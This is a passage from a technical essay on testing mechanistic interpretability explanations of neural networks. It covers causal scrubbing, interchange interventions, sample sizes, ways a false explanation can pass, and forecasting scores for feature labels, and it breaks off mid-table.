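L is the loss, a measure of error. L(network) is the loss of the untouched network, and L(random) is its loss with the correct answers shuffled among the inputs. The share is 100% if scrubbing leaves the loss unchanged and 0% if scrubbing raises it to L(random).

One test case was a small transformer that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. In the basic account, two attention heads check whether the string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, while a third checks that no bracket closes before it has opened. Redwood Research then added more detailed claims about where these heads get their information. The account recovered 88% of performance with the added claims about the first two heads, 84% with those about the third, and 72% with both sets.

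The most detailed account scored lowest because it permits the most swaps. A single run could combine pieces from up to 51 different inputs. Comparing a detailed account with a vague one by score alone is therefore unfair, since an author can nearly always raise the score by claiming less.

The bracket experiments also give a rare measurement of how much one incomplete label lowers the score. An earlier version of the basic account left out the starting bracket, so it labeled the first two heads "equal numbers of opening and closing brackets". That version recovered 88%, and the version with the corrected label recovered 93%. Someone who had only the 88% score would have had no particular reason to suspect that label.

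The percentages can also make an account look more accurate than it is. The shuffled baseline has a very high loss, 4.30, because the network is extremely confident and its confident errors add a lot to the loss. Under the account that recovered 72%, the scrubbed network had a loss of 1.22. Ignoring the brackets and always giving "balanced" a probability equal to its frequency in the data would produce a loss of about 0.57. The account still captures part of what the network does, but the scrubbed network's raw predictions were worse than that constant guess.

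The second test case was induction in a two-layer model that has attention heads but no MLPs. The usual explanation is that a second-layer head attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token, and predicts that it will come next again. This describes a real part of the mechanism but leaves out much of it. It recovered only 35%, on text that Redwood Research had selected because induction was likely to help. The explanation recovered 86% once it allowed the head to compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, allowed it to use more of the first layer's output at the current position, and separately treated three first-layer heads that attend to repeated tokens.

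A few months later, one of the researchers wrote of these scores, "I don't really know what those numbers mean", but added that results of 95% would have looked basically correct. Buck Shlegeris, another coauthor, later called the negative results the work's core contribution and said they had led the group to give up interpretability research. But a researcher who applied the method to small networks trained on modular arithmetic reported that the published explanation held up quite well.

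### When errors cancel

Causal scrubbing compares average performance before and after the swaps. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023) objects that swaps can improve the network's answers on some inputs and worsen them on others. These changes can cancel out in the average, so a false explanation can recover all of the network's performance. The method did well in the paper's first test, where a program added four digits in a fixed order and each of 24 hypotheses named a different order. Hypotheses with more mistakes about the order generally had higher losses. Cancellation became a problem when the tested system made errors of its own.

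In the simplest case, the task is to output 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. The network outputs the first bit, so it is right on 00 and 10 and wrong on 01 and 11, and its error rate is 50%. A false explanation claims that it outputs the second bit. Under this explanation, the tester may replace an input with the other input that has the same second bit. Replacing 00 with 10 turns a correct answer into a wrong one, and replacing 01 with 11 does the reverse. After random swaps, the network is right half the time on every input. The error rate is still 50%, so the false explanation recovers 100%.

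The second example is closer to a real network, because the system does much better than chance. It adds up a list of numbers, the last of which is always 1 or −1, and then mistakenly adds 2. According to the false explanation, the last number doesn't matter. Randomly swapping that number reduces the error from 2 to 0 in a quarter of cases, raises it to 4 in another quarter, and leaves it at 2 in the rest, so the average stays at 2. In both examples, looking at the loss for each input separately would have revealed the problem.

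In the discussion of *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, the causal scrubbing researchers replied partly by defending the use of averages. They argued that sometimes the goal is to explain why a network does well on average, for instance to judge whether it will also do well on new data. A score that compares outputs one by one would penalise an explanation for failing to reproduce random noise, which doesn't need explaining for that purpose.

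Shlegeris also suggested looking for the permitted swaps that do the most damage instead of making swaps at random, since every swap that an explanation permits should be harmless. A variant that picks the worst single swap for each input works well on the two-bit example. The false explanation permits swaps that make all four answers wrong, which raises the error rate from 50% to 100%. The true explanation permits no swap that changes any output, so the rate stays at 50%. According to a reply in the same discussion, the drawback is that a worst case gives less information about how wrong an explanation is.

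The better score seems to depend on the claim being tested. The average is the right measure for an explanation of why a network's average loss is low. But most circuit explanations are meant to describe how the network arrived at particular answers, and comparing the explanation with the network on each input tests this much more directly. Even that comparison can miss errors, and cancellation is only one way a false explanation can pass.

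### What a partial score means

An IIA of 0.78 could mean that an account is roughly right on all inputs, or that it is exactly right on some and fails on others. These cases call for different corrections, but you can't tell them apart from the score alone.

*Bucketing the Good Apples* reports this score for a version of GPT-2 Small that had learned to evaluate the formula "(A and B) or C". Each letter is a simple comparison between tokens that is true half of the time. The tested explanation was deliberately crude, claiming that a certain location in layer 7 carries the final answer.

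To find out where the account worked, the researchers took inputs that the network answered correctly and exchanged activations between pairs of them. They linked two inputs if the account's predictions held in both directions, then searched for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs were linked. The inputs fell into two groups, one where "A and B" was false, so the answer depended only on C, and one where "A and B" was true, so the answer was always "true". Exchanges within a group nearly always matched the account, but exchanges between groups often didn't.

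This pattern suggests that the location carries C, and that "the final answer" is the wrong label for it. Some arithmetic supports this. If the location carried only C, and the three comparisons were independent, the wrong label would pass whenever C was true in the donor, which is half of the time. When C was false there, it would pass only if the base and the donor agreed about "A and B", which they do in 10 cases out of 16. The expected IIA is therefore

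1/2 + (1/2 × 10/16) ≈ 0.81

which is close to the 0.78 that the researchers measured. So a label that is wrong about what a component carries can be right about the output in four tests out of five.

Inputs that are grouped because the exchanges between them worked will score highly whether or not the account is correct. The researchers therefore trained two classifiers to predict which group a new input would belong to, one using the truth values of A, B and C and the other using features from inside the network. Both could predict the groups of unseen inputs, so the division reflects something real about the computation. The researchers then added "A and B" to the account as a separate variable and repeated the procedure, which recovered more of the structure.

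In other cases, no single account covers most of the inputs. Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small to add three numbers, x, y and z, and tested several accounts at each of its 12 layers. Up to layer 4, the network keeps the three numbers separate. By layer 11, only the complete sum is left. In the layers between, the accounts "it has added x and y", "it has added y and z" and "it has added x and z" all get intermediate scores. The first scores highest, probably because x is already available when the network processes y, but z is not.

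They concluded that the network is in different states for different inputs, so they combined the accounts into one model, with a rule that assigns each input to one account or to none. For an input assigned to none, the model predicts only that the network produces the right sum and doesn't explain the intermediate steps. This creates a trade-off between strength (the number of inputs that get an explanation) and faithfulness (the IIA). On the addition task and a logic task, the combined models explained more inputs than single accounts did at every level of faithfulness.

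An account can also get a perfect score by specifying almost nothing. The account "the network carries x + y + z" had an IIA of 1 at every layer, including the early ones where no addition had happened. In those layers, the swapped part of the network was large enough to contain all the information that determined the output, so swapping it always produced the donor's answer. Pîslar and colleagues treat this account as trivial. A score of 0.95 on 60% of inputs for an account that specifies the intermediate steps is more informative than a perfect score for one that doesn't.

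### How many interventions a claim needs

All of these scores come from a sample of interventions, and a different sample would give a somewhat different result. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats the problem as one of ordinary statistics, and starts by requiring the tester to declare what the score is an average over. In symbols, the target is

θ = E[Y(X, I)], with X drawn from 𝒟 and I drawn from Π

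where 𝒟 is a distribution of inputs, Π is a distribution of interventions, and Y is a score between 0 and 1 for each test. Changing Π changes the claim. If an account has many variables, swapping each of them with probability 0.1 is a mild test, and swapping each with probability 0.5 is a severe one. An account can score well on the first and badly on the second without any contradiction.

When a tester fixes the number of tests, n, in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured average is within

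√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

of θ. Turned around, an error of at most ε requires n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²). For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. An error of at most 0.10 then takes 185 interventions, 0.05 takes 738, and 0.01 takes 18,445.

Many published tests are much smaller. The exchange of states in Gemma-3-4B gave the predicted capital for 92% of 40 pairs of cities. With 40 tests, Hoeffding's inequality allows an error of up to 21 percentage points. An exact calculation for pass-or-fail results gives a narrower range, from just under 80% to about 98%. If the pass mark were 80%, this sample would not quite rule out a true rate below it. Even this range assumes that the pairs are independent random draws, which is doubtful when the same city appears in several pairs.

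The formula also assumes that nobody looks at the results early. In practice, a researcher might check the score after 100, 500 and 1,000 interventions and stop when it looks good. Each look is another chance for a lucky score, so the 95% guarantee no longer holds. Asiaee replaces the single interval with a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals that, with probability 1 − δ, all contain θ at once. The simplest version divides the permitted error among the possible stopping points, and allows

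δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

at the nth. These amounts add up to δ, so the researcher can look after every test and stop at any time. The cost is a wider interval. After 738 interventions, the margin is about 0.11 instead of 0.05, and getting back to 0.05 takes about 4,170.

A second version reduces the number of interventions needed by imagining a gambler who bets against each possible value of θ. If a value is correct, the bets against it are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20. The tester can therefore reject a value such as 0.80 if the bets against it multiply the money by 20. The gambler wins quickly when the results vary little, as they do when nearly every intervention succeeds. In Asiaee's experiments, on image classifiers and on GPT-2's circuit for the Mary and John sentences, this version needed 10 to 30 times fewer interventions. Some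 apparent differences between methods had no statistical support.

Testers also like to concentrate on failures. Someone who notices that exchanges involving Nevada often fail may want to try more of them, but the plain average then underestimates how well the account does across all states. Asiaee lets the tester draw some interventions from the original distribution and the rest from wherever failures seem likely, and multiplies each result by

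w = Π(I) / q(I)

where q(I) is the probability with which the tester actually chose intervention I. Frequent choices count for less, and the average again estimates the original θ. If at least half the draws follow the original distribution, no weight exceeds 2, so a single result can't dominate the estimate.

Searching for the best location needs another correction, because a researcher who tests the "state" label at 12 layers and reports only the highest score has 12 chances to get a high score by luck. The simplest remedy is to divide δ by 12. For a fixed number of tests and a margin of 0.05, this raises the requirement from 738 to 1,235 interventions at each layer.

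## Why a false explanation can pass intervention tests

If a network behaves under intervention as an explanation predicts, it is natural to conclude that the explanation is true. That conclusion rests on five assumptions:

1. No other explanation predicts the same results.
2. The alignment describes the network, and is not a product of the search for it.
3. The edited network stays in states that it also reaches by itself.
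4. A higher score means a better account.
5. Removing a component shows what it normally does.

Researchers have found cases where each assumption fails. Some of these failures are easy to fix, while others limit what passing a test can show.

### Several accounts can fit

Nobody can check all possible explanations of a large network, so in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough that they could check every explanation. They trained the networks on logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The XOR network had two hidden layers of three neurons each.

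One search started from the network. It listed the subsets of the network that compute XOR without error, then the consistent ways to read each subset's neurons as logic gates. Many subsets worked, and a single subset had many valid readings. A second search started from the explanation. It took two different algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that carry their intermediate steps. Both algorithms reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1 in several places in the network.

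One circuit can have two readings. Suppose, as an invented example, that two neurons each count the true inputs, so each has the value 0, 1 or 2. Someone could label neuron 1 "at least one is true" by treating any value above 0.5 as a yes, and neuron 2 "both are true" by treating only values above 1.5 as a yes. XOR is then "at least one, but not both". Swapping the labels and cut-offs also gives the right answer for every input, but the two readings disagree about what each neuron does. Interchange tests can rule out some rival accounts, but in the XOR network more than one passed.

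Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a network can accept several explanations. Others could adopt stricter criteria, or require an explanation to pass several kinds of test. Accepting several explanations seems fine for engineering, but it doesn't suit the Dallas account if readers take it as a record of the steps the model went through. For that use, an author should declare in advance which accounts count as the same (for example, whether moving "the state" by one layer makes a new explanation) and then test the most plausible rivals. A perfect score would show that the account fits where the tested rivals fail, but not that it is the only account that does.

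Defining when two circuits count as the same is difficult. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to choose the next step in short logical proofs. They extracted circuits from an ordinary network and from one with 75% of its weights held at zero, then asked whether the two networks shared a circuit. For each circuit, they listed the ten attention heads with the most connections of a certain type. They measured overlap as the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

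The overlap was 0.666, or about eight shared heads out of ten. But many heads had tied scores, and the procedure broke ties by the order in which it listed them. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028, or about half a head on average. Comparing groups of connections instead of heads gave an overlap of 0.163, while a random baseline gave 0.155. The claim that these networks share a circuit therefore depended on how the procedure broke ties, which few papers would mention.

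Other claims were more robust. The ranking of three training conditions by circuit size stayed the same when Sheng and Fu repeated the extraction or represented attention differently. They recommend reporting the extraction rule, how ties are handled, a random baseline and the level at which circuits are compared.

### A flexible search can create the alignment

When researchers train an alignment, they usually use a rotation to map activations to new coordinates, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm by some map.

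Two of the assumptions suggest why. The first is that different inputs produce different activations, and the second is that the layer's activations can produce every possible output. A powerful enough map can then work out the input from the activations, compute any variable in the explanation, and convert the result of the exchange into activations that lead to the predicted output. The explanation can therefore pass because the map carries out the algorithm, even if the network doesn't.

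This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues reached an IIA of 100% on the sentences about Mary and John in untrained language models with random weights. They also aligned the algorithm with the smallest models in Pythia, a family of open language models, although those models can't do the task.

Testing on held-out inputs detects a map that has memorised its training examples, but not one that has learned to compute the variable. The proof no longer holds if the map is restricted to linear functions, but this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is growing evidence that they don't always. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy.

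One of their results suggests a practical control. As the Pythia models trained, simpler maps became enough for a perfect score. A tester can therefore run the same search on a copy of the network with random weights. If the copy scores as well, the trained network's score is not evidence about what it learned.

### Linear alignments can fail too

A linear map can still connect two things that are unrelated in the network. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, illustrate this with the false claim that the gender of a sentence's subject decides whether the verb is singular or plural. Exchanging one coordinate under a linear map has the effect

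h′ = h_base + [r · (h_donor − h_base)] w

where h is the vector of activations, r is the direction that the map reads from and w is the direction that it writes to. These two directions can differ.

Suppose, with numbers chosen for illustration, that a layer has two values. One records gender, with −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and nothing later in the network uses it. The other controls the verb, with negative values giving "is" and positive values giving "are". "The man next to the counter" is then (−1, −1) and "The woman next to the counter" is (1, −1). Let the map read gender, r = (1, 0), and write to both values, w = (1, 1). Exchanging the coordinate from "woman" into "man" gives

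(−1, −1) + 2 × (1, 1) = (1, 1)

and the network outputs "are", as the false account predicts.

A rotation has to read and write in the same direction. Here, it can raise the verb's value from −1 to at most 0, which is not quite enough. It would succeed if the genders were twice as far apart, so rotations are safer than other linear maps, but a false explanation can still pass a test that uses them.

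Sutter and colleagues found such features in real models, using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. In Llama 3.1 8B, they could use the topic of a review, food or entertainment, to control whether the model called the review positive or negative. The effect held for words the search had never used, so testing on held-out inputs doesn't solve this problem either.

Nobody would propose these accounts, because the unedited network doesn't behave that way. Addition is more worrying. Llama gets over 99% of two-digit sums right, and a plausible account says that it represents whether to carry a one. If so, exchanging that variable between 27 + 64, which needs a carry, and 18 + 11, which doesn't, should change the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. Rotations failed to produce this, but the more flexible map succeeded. Three checks suggest that it had found a parasite:

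- Removing the two dimensions that the map used barely affected addition. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, against 99.12% on average after removing random dimensions.
- The same kind of map could make the "carry" change the answer by any number from 1 to 9 instead of by ten, with at least 96.6% accuracy. No sensible account of addition predicts that.
- The direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. For a real feature, the number of a sentence's subject, the two could line up.

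The second check is probably the most useful in general, because the tester only has to try fitting some absurd explanations with the same method. If the absurd explanations score as well as the proposed one, the score isn't evidence for the proposed explanation. The proposed variable may still exist in the network in some other form.

These problems concern trained alignments. Zahedi and colleagues instead copied a whole vector from one prompt to another, at the city's name in Gemma-3-4B. This method involves no map that could connect unrelated directions, but its conclusion is less specific because the vector also contains the city and everything else the network has stored there.

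### Edits can push the network into unnatural states

Interchange interventions use values that occur in the network, but they can produce combinations that do not occur there. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, give a geometric example. Suppose all the activations for one type of input lie within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from its centre. They prove that exchanging coordinates can cause this for every shape except a box lined up with the axes. In tests of three popular methods, the edited activations also differed measurably from natural ones.

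An edit that puts the network in an unnatural state is often harmless. If later layers ignore the direction in which the edit moved an activation, or respond only to whether a value is positive, they compute the same thing as they would from a natural state. But the edit can be a problem if it activates a part of the network that natural inputs of that type never use.

Grant and colleagues construct a small network where this happens. It puts an input in class A if any of three units is active. The third unit computes

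max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

and is 0 for all four natural inputs, two in each class. A common edit adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to an input from class B. This turns (0, 0, 1, 0) into (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The first two units stay silent, but the third now has the value 0.5, so the network answers "A". The edit appears to confirm that the average difference is what the network uses to recognise class A, although the network got there by a route that it never takes naturally. In another context, the same hidden activity can produce an answer that is neither A nor B, which a test in only one context would miss.

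Their remedy is to train the alignment with a penalty that keeps each edited activation close to the average of natural activations with the same variable values. In a small artificial network, this cut the distance between edited and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007 while IIA stayed above 0.99. Alignments with smaller distances also tended to work better on new types of input. But a hidden route may still be active even when the distance is smaller. Parasite features also remain possible, because the edit may move the network into a state that is natural for some other input.

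Using several kinds of intervention helps, since a hidden route that one edit activates may stay inactive under another. Researchers then need to say what makes two interventions equally strong, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*. They edited the same group of features in Llama in two ways that differed only in how they calculated each feature's activity. The standard version switched the model's preference between "is" and "are" to the donor's on 175 of 304 inputs. When they scaled the alternative version so that both edits had the same total size, it missed 11 of these switches and made one on another input. When they instead scaled it to change the model's output probabilities by the same amount, the two versions agreed on all 304 inputs. Someone could therefore report either disagreement or perfect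 agreement from the same pair of edits, depending on how they matched strength. Matching the outputs also makes agreement about outputs more likely, so it is the weaker test.

### A worse circuit can get a higher score

Researchers often choose between candidate circuits by comparing their faithfulness. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this method picks the better of two circuits of the same size. They used four tasks with published circuits in pretrained language models and ten tasks from InterpBench, a collection of small models with known mechanisms.

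The main faithfulness score measures how closely a circuit's output probabilities match the whole model's on 100 prompts. A second measure, taken on 100 other prompts, is how often the circuit gives the same answer as the whole model or, for one task, a correct answer. A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with the higher faithfulness score does worse on the second measure.

The candidates in the first experiment were known circuits with some parts replaced by other components. The table gives the results for the four tasks in pretrained models, as shares of the roughly 50,500 pairs of candidates. The columns differ in what replaces the signals from outside the circuit.

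| | Values from other prompts | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misranked pairs | 5.7% | 15.5% | 32.1% |
| Misranked, with a gap of at least 5 percentage points | 0.7% | 5.9% | 21.0% |

The problem also affects circuits that automatic methods find. With values from other prompts, faithfulness scores misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of pairs of circuits in the pretrained models, depending on the method. The average gap in those pairs was one or two percentage points, so some of the misrankings may be due to chance. Changing the formula doesn't remove the problem, since the worse circuit scored better on all three faithfulness formulas tested in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons.

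Geng and colleagues suspected that the replaced signals were responsible, because the components inside a circuit still depend on signals from outside it. They selected 100 misranked pairs in which the mistake persisted on new prompts, and restored some of the original signals without changing the circuits. In 96 pairs, some restoration made the better circuit score higher, including on new prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the available groups of connections was enough. This is strong evidence that the replaced signals caused the mistakes, but restoring signals is not a fair way to score circuits, because the signals may contain information that the circuit could not compute.

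The practical lesson is to avoid zeros as replacement values, to measure agreement on held-out prompts directly, and not to choose between circuits with close scores. With values from other prompts, a much worse circuit rarely scored higher. But Geng and colleagues tested only whether circuits reproduce behaviour, and a circuit can do that without containing the real mechanism. They also didn't test IIA, so it is unclear how often IIA would misrank two labelled accounts.

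### Backups can hide a component's role

Removing a component may change a behaviour little even if the component normally plays an important part in it, because another component can take over. An explanation that understates the removed component's role would then pass the test.

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, compare this to a standard puzzle about causes. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so the bottle still breaks when her throw is removed, even though her throw was the cause.

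GPT-2's circuit for the sentences about Mary and John contains such a pair. Its name mover heads help produce the right name, and backup name movers become active when those heads are ablated. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured each group's effect as

effect = Y(normal run) − Y(run with the group's activations from another prompt)

where Y is the network's preference for the right name over the wrong one. The effect was 0.14 for the name movers and 0.74 for the backups. Taken at face value, these numbers support an explanation that reverses the two groups' roles.

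One remedy is to stop the backups from reacting. When the experimenters replaced a group's activations, they also held some later components at their values from the normal run. The name movers' effect rose to 1.16, and the backups' was 0.60. Researchers usually don't know in advance which components to hold, so the experimenters averaged the results over many random choices. Another option is to remove components in sets, so that a main component and its backup are sometimes both missing.

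Holding components fixed doesn't always help. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' searches for circuits, holding every eligible later component fixed worsened results on all three of their measures in GPT-2 and Llama. In Qwen3-1.7B, it improved one measure and worsened the other two. Removing sets of components helped more consistently.

A large effect can also mislead, because many tasks may depend on the same component. To check for this, researchers remove the same circuit during other tasks and subtract the average damage there from the damage to the target task. In Qwen3-1.7B, one established search method matched the best methods at disrupting the target on four of five tasks. But on three of the five, removing the circuits it found damaged the other tasks more, on average, than the target.

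A large drop after ablation shows that the behaviour depends on the component, but not that the component has a special role in it. A small drop is weak evidence for any conclusion until someone has checked whether other components can compensate. The "state" neurons in Llama are good candidates for this check, because changing their activity didn't change the model's answer about Dallas, and other neurons may have compensated.

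## What a reader can predict from the explanation

In an interchange test, the prediction comes from a formal model. Once someone has translated the Dallas explanation into variables and rules, a computer can work out that the network should answer "Sacramento". But most people who use an explanation have only the text. They read that a group of features represents Texas, and predict from that what the network will do.

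Predictability measures how well a reader can use the explanation to forecast something unseen. The reader may be a person or a language model, and might forecast which words activate a group of features, how much the group favours each answer, or what the network outputs after an intervention. The experimenter then compares the forecasts with measurements. This avoids the translation step, so no translator can pick a favourable reading. However, the score also depends on the reader. Someone who knows that Austin is the capital of Texas can forecast a good deal even from a bad explanation.

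### From single neurons to groups

The idea comes from work on single neurons. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the simulation score. A language model uses a neuron's description to predict how active the neuron is on each token of a text, and the score is the correlation between the predictions and the true values. The following year, the research group EleutherAI compared the score with alternatives and pointed out that it is lenient towards broad descriptions. Suppose a neuron is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Predictions based only on the description "responds to 'stop'" will be wrong for some tokens, but can still correlate highly with the true values.

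EleutherAI also labelled and scored every feature in a published circuit. One feature near the end of the circuit was active on a jumble of function words and punctuation, but it consistently promoted words like "she" and "her". Describing the feature by the words it promotes is good, but it doesn't help a reader predict which words activate the feature, so the description would get a failing simulation score. Many of the features that matter most in a circuit are like this, such as "say Austin", and scoring their labels requires having a reader predict the features' effects.

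Arora and colleagues therefore gave each supernode two descriptions in *ADAG*, one of what drives it and one of what it promotes. They started from two quantities for each neuron:

input attribution of token i = xᵢ · ∂a/∂xᵢ

output contribution to answer j = a × ∂zⱼ/∂a

Here a is the neuron's activation, xᵢ is the vector for input token i, and zⱼ is the network's score for answer j before it becomes a probability. The derivatives measure how much one quantity changes when another changes slightly. Averaging over the neurons in a supernode gives one number for each input token and one for each likely answer.

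A language model then received the prompts with the highest-scoring tokens marked, and wrote a description of what drives the supernode. A second model received this description and the unmarked prompts, and predicted the number for every token. For outputs, the first model received the contributions as whole numbers from −10 to 10, and the second predicted them from the description. In both cases, the score is the correlation between the predicted and true numbers across all the prompts.

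The table gives results for the eight supernodes people picked out by hand in Llama's Dallas circuit. An expert wrote the human descriptions from the same information the model had.

| Supernode | Human, inputs | Human, outputs | Model, inputs | Model, outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.784 | 0.610 | 0.941 | 0.946 |
| Texas | 0.925 | 0.951 | 0.871 | 0.997 |
| capital | 0.907 | 0.792 | 0.928 | 0.828 |
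| location | 0.618 | 0.579 | 0.771 | 0.739 |
| say Austin | 0.665 | 0.598 | 0.437 | 0.598 |
| say a capital | 0.853 | 0.518 | 0.797 | 0.727 |
| say a location | 0.545 | 0.656 | 0.465 | 0.846 |
| state | 0.933 | 0.477 | 0.981 | 0.810 |
| Mean | 0.779 | 0.648 | 0.774 | 0.812 |

On average, the model's descriptions were about as good as the expert's for inputs and clearly better for outputs. But the model's figures are for the best of 20 candidates, chosen by the same score, which can raise the results considerably. If candidates' scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best of 20 would beat the average one by about 0.19. Arora and colleagues report substantial gains from going from 5 samples to 20. Since the model's best descriptions only matched the expert's on inputs, its typical input description was probably worse.

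The input and output scores for the same supernode can also differ widely. The expert's description of what drives the "state" group scored 0.933, but the description of what it promotes scored 0.477. Anyone who saw only the first score would think people understood this group well.

These correlations may not show how well a reader could predict new behaviour. The reader predicted numbers for the same prompts the writer had used, so the writer had already seen the true numbers, though the reader had not. The prompts also all follow one template, and a reader could probably guess without help that "Dallas" and "capital" are the words that matter. No reader was tested without a description, so it's unclear how much of a score like 0.9 comes from the description. Finally, doubling every prediction doesn't change the correlation, so a reader can rank the answers correctly without knowing whether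 removing the group would change the network's choice.

### Switching off labelled groups

In the next experiment, Arora and colleagues used their method to sort Llama's neurons into 64 groups, label each group, and switch the groups off one at a time. For the Dallas prompt, switching off most groups made little difference, and the effects of the exceptions matched their labels. Without the group labelled "capital city first token", the network's top answer became "Texas", at 93.4%. Without an inhibitory group labelled "not[southern capitals]", the probability of "Austin" rose from 96.5% to 98.4%.

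They also published results for two other prompts, whose correct answers are Sacramento and Atlanta. A reader who had learned the labels from the Dallas prompt would do less well on these:

- Switching off "Dallas Texas" had nearly halved the probability of "Austin". Switching off its counterpart "Los Angeles California" left "Sacramento" at 89.1%, compared with about 94% when most other groups were off.
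- Switching off "state name bias" should make the network less likely to answer with a state. On the Atlanta prompt, where the network wrongly prefers "Georgia", it did. On the Sacramento prompt, "California" stayed rare, while "Sacramento" fell to 74.2% and "Los" rose to 14.6%.
- Atlanta is a southern capital, so switching off "not[southern capitals]" should have helped it. Its probability fell to 26.6%, from about 34% with most of the weak groups off.

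Some of these effects are small, and other neurons may have compensated, so the labels may still be correct. But a reader couldn't have used them to predict even the direction of some effects on prompts from the same template.

Arora and colleagues also studied a prompt that sometimes gets Llama to give harmful medical advice. In it, the user has five pills left over, can't remember which to take next, and complains about earlier "ridiculous" advice. The unedited network gave harmful advice in 28% of responses. The researchers then switched groups of neurons off or doubled their activity, and sampled 50 responses for each change. The forecasts in the second column come from a plain reading of the labels; Arora and colleagues did not write them down in advance.

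| Label | Expected effect of switching the group off | Harmful when off | Harmful when doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| pills safety redirect | more harmful advice | 88% | 20% |
| medication safety deflection | more harmful advice | 0% | 38% |
| unsafe pill advice framing | less harmful advice | 56% | 38% |
| ridiculous-to-introductory | unclear | 12% | 90% |
| urgent medication reminders | unclear | 0% | 52% |

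Of the three labels that give a clear forecast, only one correctly predicts the direction of the change when the group is turned off, although the correlations had supported all three. Across more than 150 variants of the prompt, harmful advice was rarer when "medication safety deflection" was more influential (r = −0.57) and slightly more common when "unsafe pill advice framing" was (r = 0.24). A reader who uses a label to predict the effect of an intervention can therefore be wrong even when the label accurately summarises such correlations.

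The label "ridiculous-to-introductory" has the opposite problem, because a reader could hardly guess from it that the group is one of the two that Arora and colleagues found most effective for steering the network. The labels are short summaries of longer descriptions, and readers might have predicted better from those.

### Matching descriptions to features and texts

Patel and colleagues used easier tasks to compare supernodes made by GPT-5 mini with those made by people, on 15 attribution graphs from Gemma-2-2B. In feature detection, a language model gets the description of a supernode and ten descriptions of single features, and must pick the one feature that belongs to the supernode. In text detection, it gets ten texts and must pick the five that activate features in the supernode.

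| Supernodes | Feature detection | Text detection |
|---|---|---|
| Made by people | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Made by GPT-5 mini, 100 most influential features | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| Made by GPT-5 mini, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

The random groups score a little above guessing because a description of unrelated features still mentions some of them. This baseline measures how much of a score comes from the procedure alone, and both kinds of real supernode score far above it.

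GPT-5 mini's large lead in feature detection is less impressive than it looks, because the task doesn't involve the network. The reader matches one description with another, so false feature descriptions could still score 100%. GPT-5 mini also formed its groups by reading the feature descriptions, so the members of a group probably have similar ones. People also group features by their role in a particular prompt, and features grouped this way can have quite different descriptions. The lead almost disappears on text detection, which does depend on what activates the features.

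Even text detection is an easy test of an explanation. The wrong options all came from features outside the supernodes, so the reader never had to tell "Texas" from "say Austin". A reader could confuse those two supernodes and still score well. Drawing the wrong options from other supernodes in the same graph would test the distinctions that the explanation relies on.

The results also depend on the reader. When Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced GPT-5 mini and read the same descriptions, text detection fell from 81.8% to 72.0% for the human groups and from 83.2% to 70.9% for the automatic ones.

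On the 100 questions about capitals, the method found the intermediate state or country in 97. In two of the other three graphs, the method left a suitable feature ungrouped, and the third graph had no suitable feature. This is a good result for the grouping method, but it is less informative as a forecast, because anyone who has read the question can guess, for example, that a group about Texas will appear.

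The steering check comes closer to what a user of the explanation needs. Patel and colleagues suppressed the intermediate supernode and also tried doubling its activity. Doubling it raised the probability of the right answer, even on questions the model had got wrong. But many rival labels would also support the prediction that suppressing an important group hurts the answer. On arithmetic prompts, Patel and colleagues found that the labels were too coarse to capture structure that other researchers had already described.

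### A forecasting test for a whole account

None of these scores covers a complete circuit explanation, which describes several groups and how they combine. In a suitable test, the reader would predict the results of specified interventions, such as what the network will answer if someone copies in one group's activations from the Oakland prompt. The writer has to finish the explanation before anyone chooses the interventions. Some of the interventions should leave the answer unchanged, because otherwise a reader could do well by always predicting a change.

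The questions also have to refer to the groups by neutral codes, such as "group A", so that a reader has to look up the group in the account. A question that asks what happens when someone switches off "the Texas features" reveals the label to every reader.

Three readers should answer the same questions. The first gets the account, the second gets the same account with the labels shuffled among the groups, and the third gets only the prompt, the network's usual answer and the list of questions. The table shows how this might work for the Dallas account, where group A is labeled "Texas" and group B is labeled "say a capital". The shuffled version swaps the two labels. The forecasts are invented, and the second outcome is assumed.

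| Claim | True? | With account | Shuffled labels | Task only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
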